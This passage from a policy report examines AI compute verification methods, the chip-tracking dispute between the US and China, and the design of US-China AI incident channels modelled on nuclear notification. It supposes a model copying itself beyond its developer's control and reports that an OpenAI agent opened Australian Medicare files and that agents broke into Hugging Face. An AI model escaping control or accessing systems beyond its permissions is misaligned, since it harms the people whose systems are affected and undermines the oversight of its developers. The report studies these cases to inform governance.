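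*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the components of these devices, known as FlexHEGs, including versions for chips already in use. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The second processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so rival engineers would find it easier to inspect. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) still describes FlexHEGs as conceptual. Both governments would also have to trust that nobody had hidden anything in the design. Shavit suggests using published designs for the security parts of chips, so that a suspicious government could study them itself.

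### Re-running part of a training run

A developer may declare that it trained a model on certain data. A verifier could confirm this by repeating the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original. Shavit therefore adapts a method called proof of learning, in which the verifier repeats only a few short segments of the run.

The developer saves the weights at regular points during training, along with the data and settings it used. The verifier picks two neighbouring points at random, starts from the first set of weights and trains on the same data. If *W* is the developer's second set of weights and *W*′ is the verifier's, the stretch passes when

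‖*W* − *W*′‖ < ε

The two sets must differ by less than a small amount, ε. They will rarely match exactly, because tiny hardware errors build up even in honest training.

Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations is divided into 1,000 equal stretches and the verifier repeats ten of them. That takes 10²⁴ operations, or about 39 days on 1,000 H100 chips working at 30 per cent of their maximum speed. If one stretch in ten were false and every false stretch failed the test when repeated, the verifier would still miss them all about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Repeating 30 stretches would reduce that to about 4 per cent but take nearly four months on the same chips.

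Of all the methods, this one can reveal the most about a training run, including its size, its data and how the developer trained the model. It also requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes that the two sides build a small, isolated cluster that both trust and that releases only the verdict, as in the sealed environment for testing models. Scher and Thiergart call such a cluster "a tall order". Researchers have also fooled earlier versions of proof of learning, and Shavit thinks a version reliable enough to use between governments may be a long way off.

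An inspector who confirms the declared runs still doesn't know what the chips did the rest of the time. The inspector can compare the declared work with the cluster's capacity, which researchers call compute accounting, but the figures won't match exactly. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that a developer honestly reports as 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. The inspector has to decide how large a gap to accept.

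### Monitoring and limiting the network

Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching network taps, devices that intercept this traffic and check it against the work the owner has declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips. The traffic would reveal a great deal about a model, so both governments would have to approve the device that analyses it. Other sensors could measure power use, which reveals less about the model but is weaker evidence that the owner's declaration is accurate.

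Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler approach of limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have fast connections inside the group but a very slow one to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, 100,000 tokens a second is less than half a megabyte a second.

Training is different because groups must keep sharing updates to the model. For a model with 400 billion parameters, one full update at two bytes per parameter is 800 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one megabyte a second would take more than nine days, and a large run needs many thousands of updates.

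An inspector could check this limit by looking at the cables and equipment, without reading any code. But the limit would block some permitted uses, such as generating video. It may also stop being effective, since researchers are finding ways to train models with much less communication between sites.

### Inspecting a random sample

All these methods become more credible if inspectors can visit the data centre. They would compare serial numbers with the inventory, look for signs of tampering and perhaps install cameras. Such inspections have good precedents. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile sites for years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps cameras in tamper-proof containers at nuclear facilities.

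Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a share *f* of the chips took part in an undeclared run, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips took part in a training run, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent did, the sample must be about 3,000. These figures hold for almost any large stock of chips, but a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors need a larger sample. Shavit estimated that to catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would need to examine 7 chips a year from an owner with 1,000, and 771 from an owner with 100,000.

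The formula also assumes that an inspected chip holds evidence of what it has computed. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a hash about once every ten days, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. To allow for chips that saved none, inspectors must sample about 314 chips instead of 300. If chips keep no records, an inspector can confirm that they are present but cannot tell what they have computed.

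Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. If the world had ten million chips, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips, which would require about twice as many inspectors, but they would still form a small organisation by government standards.

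A country that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centres could send chips to the inspectors instead. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that American officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. They think this would cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. Inspections between the United States and China would have to use a neutral location, an option Shavit also considered.

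The value of a visit depends on how well inspectors check the equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged plan to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors said the plan included showing inspectors fake servers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should confirm that equipment works instead of trusting its labels.

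The methods differ in how much the owner has to reveal and how close they are to use:

| Method | What it can prove | What the owner reveals | Authors' estimate of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Who owns each listed chip and where it should be | Total computing power and its location | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance of a server | Each chip's rough location | About one year (Avellar and Grunewald) or two to four (Scher and Thiergart) |
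| Attestation with FlexHEGs | What a chip held in memory or ran | Little in principle, but the device can see everything | Two to five years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Partial re-running | That a declared run happened as described | Code, data and weights, inside a trusted cluster | One to five years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Network taps | That chips did only the declared work | Traffic between chips, inside an approved device | Needs more research (Baker and colleagues) |
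| Network limits | That a group of chips could not join a large run | Cables and layout, but no code | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| On-site inspection | That the listed chips are present and intact | The inside of the data centre | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |

Most of the methods that engineers could use soonest need physical access, which governments are reluctant to give, and the methods that need less access depend on unfinished equipment. Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024, but the equipment will progress only if somebody funds the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, still found many designs and far fewer deployable mechanisms.

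### Undeclared sites

The biggest gap is undeclared data centres, because sampling, attestation and re-running can only check chips that inspectors know about. Seismologists could detect the tremor from an underground explosion wherever it happened, but a training run produces no signal that a distant instrument can pick up. Nuclear inspectors have had this problem too. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it concentrated on inspecting particular facilities.

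According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips), mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

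A site with 10,000 H100 chips working at 30 per cent of their maximum speed would need about 39 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and more than a year to reach 10²⁶. An agreement covering only the very largest training runs might therefore work despite some uncertainty about hidden sites, but one with a low threshold probably would not. This uncertainty will matter more if governments lower their thresholds to keep up with more efficient training.

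Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, including a 2025 report on verification by Harack and colleagues at Oxford. All eight include ways to control declared chips, but two have no measures for finding hidden ones. The Oxford report's measures for finding hidden chips include satellites, checks on electricity use and protection for whistleblowers.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Tracking should work well for new chips but would help much less with the millions already sold. For those, governments would depend heavily on intelligence agencies and on employees willing to report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and close to ready, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

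Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts may be too pessimistic. It comes from one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies can probably see more. But a government can't easily show a rival, or its own public, evidence that depends on secret sources.

### The dispute over chip tracking

The first serious debate about location checks has been over American export controls. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced chips. The bill does not specify a technique, so measuring signal delay would qualify. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Avellar and Grunewald, writing that September, mention no later vote.

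China reacted before the bill had reached that stage. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The agency cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions and American experts' claims that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the agency does not seem to have published evidence of any since.

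In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers would choose whether to install the software, which was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described the technology as under development.

A signal-delay check doesn't require the ability to switch off a chip. But Chinese officials had reason to link the two ideas, because Western researchers often do. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. The Oxford proposal does not, though it includes licences that a chip needs to keep working. Baker and colleagues recommend caution about devices that can both check compliance and enforce it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

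The American scheme is also one-sided. An American company would check where American chips are to help enforce American law, and China would learn nothing about data centres in the United States. An agreement between the two countries would need servers that both trust, designs that both can study, and the same checks on Chinese-made chips. A system built into Nvidia's products would reveal less as China uses more of its own chips.

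Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls are a good opportunity to test methods that a later agreement could use. That is probably right for the engineering, but the test may do some political harm, because Chinese officials have now encountered location checks as a tool for keeping chips out of their country. If American engineers proposed the same check for a treaty, Beijing might already regard it as a backdoor.

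### Did the dialogues contribute?

These methods originated outside the dialogues. Shavit published his system seven months before the first IDAIS meeting, drawing on earlier work on proof of learning and nuclear inspections. The later papers came from Western think tanks, universities and non-profits. ARIA's support for FlexHEGs resembles the research funding that the Venice scientists wanted, but it comes from a single British agency rather than a global fund, and nothing shows that their statement prompted it.

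The Venice meeting had one clear influence on research. Scher and Thiergart organised their report around three goals, and they say they chose one of them, confirming that a model's test results are authentic, partly because it was prominent in the Venice statement. They also cite American and European rules as a reason, so they might well have chosen the same goal without the meeting.

The dialogues also gave the subject an audience in both countries. Venice participants included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, and the statement they helped produce mentions mechanisms on AI chips. A Western engineer could learn a great deal by asking them which checks China might accept, but if anyone has, the answers are not public. The clearest Chinese reaction on record is still the summons of Nvidia by a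 regulator responding to American politics.

Chinese and Western researchers have done joint technical work on AI safety in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Yao, Xue, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were on its steering committee. James Petrie, who co-wrote the FlexHEG papers, contributed alongside researchers from Huawei and Alibaba.

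The people needed for joint work on chips were therefore already in the same project. But in the Singapore document, "verification" mainly means checking that an AI system works as its designers intended, and the executive summary doesn't discuss inspecting chips or data centres. The closest it comes to the Venice request is research on secure ways to test models. No joint Chinese and Western team is known to have built or attacked a chip-monitoring device. A small project of this kind, perhaps on a published design for a signal-delay check, would probably build more trust than another paper from one side.

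### The four questions

Officials could propose chip checks themselves, as American lawmakers have, but the American bill served US export controls and Beijing treated it as a threat. A mutual system is harder for either government to propose, since each would suspect the other of wanting to look inside its data centres. Chinese scientists had backed the Venice statement ten months before the Nvidia summons, which made it a promising place to start, but the statement doesn't seem to have protected the idea once the American bill appeared.

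The Venice text called for states and others to fund research, but it did not specify which chips to monitor, what their owners should disclose or what would count as a breach. The technical papers are far more precise about detection. Shavit's formula, for example, gives the number of chips a government must inspect to be as certain as it wants of detecting a breach. The papers mostly leave governments to decide the rule itself, and Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect verification does not help if the rule does not reduce the danger.

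In September 2024, inspectors could already have counted chips, watched data centres and checked network cables if governments had let them in. Methods for showing what a chip had computed without revealing secrets existed only as designs. Two years later, chip location checks have come closest to ordinary use, but rivals have not tested any of these methods on each other.

No government has adopted chip checks as part of an agreement on AI. The American bill comes closest to an official result, but there is no evidence that IDAIS influenced it. Scher and Thiergart's choice of goals is better evidence of influence than exists for most dialogues, but only of influence on researchers, who would still have to persuade two governments to admit each other's inspectors.

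## Emergency agreements and incident channels for AI

In Venice in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed emergency agreements in case registers, red lines and chip inspections fail to stop a dangerous AI system before it does harm. Under these agreements, national authorities would report incidents and follow plans made in advance. Two years later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. This is closer to what the scientists requested than anything the two countries have agreed about training runs or chips. But by early December 2026, the governments had not publicly defined an incident or said who would answer a call.

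### The Venice plan

The scientists wanted governments to prepare "regardless of their development timescale", in other words without first agreeing when very advanced AI will arrive. This was sensible, because Chinese and American experts often disagree about timing. The emergency passage of the statement that IDAIS published has four parts:

- developers register their models and disclose information about them to a national authority;
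- developers and authorities report incidents;
- authorities agree on tripwires, which are capabilities or events that trigger a set response;
- authorities write contingency plans, and together a global plan for severe incidents.

Suppose a model under test copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control. If governments had made this a tripwire, the developer would have to stop the system and alert its national authority without first debating whether the event was serious. The authority would know from the register what the model could do. It would then warn its foreign counterparts, and everyone would follow a plan that already listed which cloud companies to call and which networks to disconnect.

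An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that each state adopted a minimum set of measures. The text is ambiguous about whether these include incident reporting. In one passage the authorities commit to reporting, but a later passage lists only registration, disclosure and tripwires as examples of what the body would ensure. That passage leaves "experts and safety authorities" to set up reporting and contingency plans.

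The scientists also left out most of what a duty officer would need to know. They did not define an incident, and they did not say whether the developer, its government or the victim must give notice, or how soon. They said a government that receives a warning should consult a plan, but nobody had written the plan, and they described no other steps.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold an official AI dialogue, and the first session took place that September in New York, during a round of trade talks. According to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China planned to handle the follow-up through the same trade mechanism. That gives the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings, but it also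 ties discussion of AI emergencies to tariff negotiations.

On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. They differ in Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "AI" and in the timing of the next exchange, which the Americans expected "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. Neither president had promised new rules. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

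The Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. The best public clue is Bessent's statement before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

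It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks. The planned dialogue seems to have been a separate event, although the meeting could be called an exchange of views on AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue, and a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month five days after the presidents met. Neither government seems to have published a result since.

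Other disputes between the US and China could easily interrupt the work. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may end too, because the same officials run both.

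### What counts as an incident?

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Each would need a different person at the other end of the line. A central banker could help with a market crash but could do little to stop an escaped agent.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

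Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning, because officials would hear about an intrusion before anyone knew how much damage it had done, but it could also produce many notices. If companies in one country ran ten million agent tasks a day and one in a million ended in unauthorised access abroad, there would be ten notices a day, and staff might soon stop reading them carefully. Chan's version would produce far fewer notices, but some would arrive only after serious harm, such as a hospital closing.

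The governments could use both thresholds. A technical office would receive routine notices of unauthorised access, and a senior official would hear at once about serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. She distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government will probably admit an accident more readily than an attack, so it helps if governments can send the first notice without specifying which it was.

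Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already requires most network operators to report relatively serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, but that rule doesn't necessarily cover a developer whose agent causes trouble elsewhere. In the United States, California has a reporting law and New York will soon have one, but AI developers have no general federal duty to report incidents.

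A notice also reveals sensitive information. If the United States warned Beijing that a model had escaped from a test, Beijing would learn that the company has a model capable of escaping, and perhaps how it did so. The victim may not want its security flaw described to anyone. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. This is a good reason to keep the first notice short.

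### More detailed designs

Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent organisation for the channel in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Its four functions would be agreeing on definitions and categories of incident, sharing information routinely, establishing notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian fields. The governments would introduce these arrangements in phases.

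The four functions are in a sensible order. Officials who have already argued over definitions and exchanged ordinary information would know each other before the first emergency. The review afterwards would also let both governments correct a bad threshold, which matters because they will probably choose the first one without much evidence.

The model for this dialogue is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see value in them. They would adapt the maritime talks, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the defence telephone link to handle physical military incidents involving AI. Beijing cancelled both sets of talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and declined a call on the telephone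 link six months later. The maritime talks resumed in 2024, so the precedent supports a weaker claim than theirs, that these channels can survive a crisis but may be unavailable during one.

The Track II group that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations helped convene in October 2025 proposed a high-level dialogue on "loss of control" scenarios among leading laboratories and safety experts, "not subject to bilateral pressures". This was its closest proposal to an incident channel, which it did not specifically request. The participants also wanted contact points that would survive changes of government, and a promise by each country not to attack the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They noted that the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security. In an incident notice, a translator might therefore turn a report of an accident into a report of an attack, or the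 reverse.

In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for containment standards and an incident registry. Containment standards are rules for keeping a system inside the environment its developer intended. Unlike a hotline, a registry helps researchers find patterns across many incidents, most of them too small to justify a call to a rival.

| Proposal | What counts as an incident | Who gives notice | How fast | What follows |
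|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | "Severe" incidents, undefined | Unclear; national authorities coordinate | No deadline | A global plan, still to be written |
| National Committee Track II | Discussion of loss-of-control scenarios | Contact points, with no duty to report | No deadline | Further discussion |
| Godek and Elmgren | Categories that both governments agree | Officials, under agreed procedures | Left to those procedures | Consultation and review |
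| Official US-China channel | Undefined | Each government; no agency named | No deadline | Undefined |

### What nuclear notification can teach

The Soviet government first publicly acknowledged the explosion at Chernobyl on 28 April 1986, two days after it happened and after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which answers most of the questions the Venice scientists left open.

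The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, then add what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken, and keep this information up to date. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all times. A state may mark information as confidential.

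An AI agreement could copy this structure almost unchanged. States have to report an accident only if it could harm another state, so a laboratory would not have to tell foreigners about one that stayed inside its own building. Negotiators also avoided the hardest military question by making reports of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. Washington and Beijing would probably need a similar exception for military AI.

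Governments have less incentive to disclose AI incidents than nuclear accidents. After Chernobyl, every government knew that foreign instruments would detect a large radioactive release within days, so there was little point in hiding one. The victim of an AI intrusion may notice it without knowing that an AI agent was responsible or whose agent it was, so a government that stays silent is more likely to avoid being identified.

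In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted the idea since the early 1980s. Staff work around the clock and exchange written messages in fixed formats, mostly about routine events. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a strategic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

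Ordinary messages keep the staff in practice and make an unusual one easier to recognise. Routine messages have also proved durable. Russia stopped sending notifications under the New START arms treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would continue to announce missile launches. An AI channel would need routine traffic too. Governments might give each other advance notice of large tests of AI hacking skills, so a rival detecting stray activity would know whom to ask.

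The centres' history also suggests that a channel can deliver a warning but can't settle who is responsible or what should follow. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the link to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message arrived but didn't settle either question.

A government may refuse to answer even a working crisis line. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over the defence telephone link. China refused, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Refusing a call between ministers is a way to show anger because the call is a political gesture. A written notice between technical offices carries much less political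 meaning, and the two governments could agree that the receiving office must acknowledge it within an hour and that doing so concedes nothing.

### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

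Suppose the United States and Australia had already agreed that a developer must tell its own government within 72 hours of discovering such an incident, and that the government must warn the affected state within another 24. European data protection law already gives organisations 72 hours to report many breaches to a regulator, so this isn't an unusual demand. The public timeline puts the discovery only in "August", so the deadline depends on the day:

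| | Discovery on 1 August | Discovery on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Days between the event and discovery | 44 | 74 |
| Notice due in Canberra | 5 August | 4 September |
| Days late on 10 September | 36 | 6 |

The notice would have been late in either case. But even on the earlier date, more than half of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew anything, and a deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened that delay. A deadline that started with the event would have expired on 22 June, before the company knew enough to meet it. The containment standards that the 400 scientists asked for would help more if they required companies to check their agents' network activity every day.

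Following the Chernobyl convention, the notice might have looked like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 18 June 2026; Medicare files |
| System | An OpenAI agent, with its version and the task it was doing |
| Discovery | The date in August, and how the company found out |
| Access | Which files the agent opened, and whether it copied or changed any |
| Traces | The accounts and network addresses the agent used |
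| Cause | Whether anyone told the agent to look for the files |
| Action | Whether the company has stopped the agent and kept its logs |
| Follow-up | A contact person and the time of the next update |

OpenAI could have left several of these items blank at first, but the traces should be included from the start because they let the victim check the story. Australian investigators could have compared the network addresses with their own records and found out what else the agent had visited.

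This would be even more important between rivals. The Straits Times quotes a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which Christopher LaRoche finds it unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government could also use the channel to blame an escaped agent for an operation the government itself had ordered. A notice is harder to fake if it includes traces the recipient can check and a time by which the activity will stop. If the intrusion continues after that time, the recipient has reason to doubt the explanation.

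If the files had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the current channel might not have helped much in June or July. Chinese investigators could have noticed an intrusion from American addresses and asked Washington about it, but American officials would have had no report to consult, because OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion. A useful channel would let a victim ask questions as well as receive warnings, and each government would need the power to make companies search their logs for answers.

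It is also unclear whether the Medicare case would have qualified. It meets Triolo's trigger because an agent opened files on a foreign government's system, but it would meet Chan's only if the access caused serious harm. Australia is also not part of the US-China channel. The international body in the Venice plan would have covered the case if both Australia and the United States had joined.

### Did unofficial proposals shape the channel?

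Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, one of the conveners of the Venice meeting, said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a source when writing policies and regulations. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* published his remark in an account of the event, so he can't have been referring to a channel announced two years later. He gave no example of a rule that had changed, but as a well-connected Chinese convener, he was in a position to know whether officials read the statements.

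Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, is a better lead. Its writer spoke to core participants in US-China Track II talks, a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The commentary lists three practical directions for the November dialogue. The second covers nearly the same questions that the Venice statement left open: which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report.

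The commentary suggests that Track II participants and people close to the Chinese negotiators were thinking about the same problems, and that at least one state-linked writer had listened to both groups. It doesn't show that the participants gave the negotiators the idea, because the two governments had already agreed on the channel, and anyone who tried to make an undefined channel work would soon ask the same questions.

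The American side's plans may also be linked to the Track II dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed the channel and the planned exchange of testing practices in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking to the National Committee, one of the dialogue's conveners. The Track II participants had recommended talks on compatible testing methods a year earlier and had asked for formal links to official talks in 2026. But testing had been a common subject for years, and Bessent may have chosen the audience for other reasons.

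The events of summer 2026 are a simpler explanation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, neither government needed a scientists' statement to see why it might want to talk to the other. Before the summit, Bessent's subjects were uncontrolled agents and attacks by non-state groups, which resemble that summer's news more than the wording from Venice. Hotlines were also familiar. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963, and in 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on one for problems in handling cybercrime requests.

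Godek and Elmgren's report appeared in the month officials were due to meet, so it could more easily have influenced the details of the talks than the decision to hold them. In October, experts also discussed practical steps at a Brookings event, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Any visible influence from unofficial proposals will probably be in a definition of "incident" or a standard form for notices. The governments have published neither.

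### The four questions

Officials could have proposed an incident channel themselves, since governments have used hotlines for decades and a channel is easy to announce. Defining a reportable incident would be harder for them, because the companies have most of the technical knowledge and Chinese officials might read an American definition as a request for a list of Chinese laboratories' failures. A joint group of scientists could write a definition, test it on cases such as the Medicare files and give it to both governments at once. The Venice participants were well suited to this, but they proposed only a general plan.

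The scientists' text gave national authorities specific jobs and described the institution that would bring them together. It didn't set a threshold or deadline for reporting accidents, so a government that didn't disclose one for three months could still claim to be following the text.

Governments had used warning channels for decades before 2024, but they had no reliable way to discover that another government had failed to send a warning. Victims can sometimes detect an intrusion, but a rival government would probably learn of an accident that stays inside a laboratory only from a spy or a whistleblower. The Chernobyl convention avoids most of this problem by requiring notice only when an accident may harm another state.

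Governments have adopted the channel in official statements, the two most important ones jointly, but they have not adopted the international body, the tripwires or the contingency plans. The evidence that the Venice scientists contributed is weak. It consists of Zhang's general remark, a similar list of questions in a Chinese commentary and the proposal's earlier date. No official is known to have credited the statement, and the summer's incidents would probably have led the two governments to a hotline without it.

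## Verification and arms control expertise among the participants

When Kennedy played down the proposal for sealed seismic stations in 1962, he complained, among other things, that the American scientists who had signed it included no seismologists. A sceptic could make a similar criticism of the AI dialogues. IDAIS has asked for registers, verifiable red lines, functions built into chips and emergency plans, but none of the 58 people who signed its first four statements seems to have made a career of inspecting weapons or negotiating the treaties that allow inspection. A few of them know more about verification than their job titles suggest, and some other dialogues have recruited differently.

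### Who signed

IDAIS lists 19 signatories for Oxford, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai, most with a job title. The count below uses these titles to place each person in one group. People with both a company and a university post are grouped by whichever post IDAIS lists first. Computer science professors count as AI researchers unless they are best known for work on computer security. Heads of non-profit laboratories also count as AI researchers, and people from think tanks, standards bodies and regulators count as policy experts.

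Four participants are listed without a title. The Carnegie Endowment identifies Fu Ying as a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Benjamin Prud'homme under Mila, a Quebec AI institute where he works on policy. Dan Baer is presumably the Carnegie scholar of that name, a former US ambassador. This report has not classified the fourth, Maria Eitel, by expertise.

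| Background | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and related research | 12 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| AI policy, law and standards | 5 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| Industry | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Diplomacy or high political office | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Chip or security engineering | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Inspection or treaty negotiation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
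| Unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 | 58 |

Another copy of the lists, on IDAIS's page at the research non-profit FAR.AI, adds Conor McGurk to the Oxford and Beijing lists, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song to the Venice list. All three signed other statements, so the total is still 58, but Song would raise the number of security engineers at Venice from one to two. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the same 19 Oxford names and dates that meeting to 18–20 October 2023.

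Policy experts account for most of the growth. None of the three security engineers, Ed Felten, Dawn Song and Kwok-Yan Lam, signed in Shanghai, where the scientists asked for red lines that governments could verify. No signatory is listed as working at a company that designs or makes chips, although the Venice statement proposed building checks into chips.

The zero in the table refers to main careers, but two of the diplomats have related experience. Fu headed the Chinese delegation at talks with the United States and North Korea about the North's nuclear programme in April 2003. Baer, if he is the Carnegie scholar, represented the United States at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members exchange military data and inspect each other's forces. Both would know how governments argue over inspections, although leading a delegation is different from designing an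 inspection.

The signatory lists also leave out some attendees. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory. Concordia AI's newsletter links British government officials to the Beijing meeting, but none appear on the published list. An experienced inspector could therefore have advised the scientists without signing.

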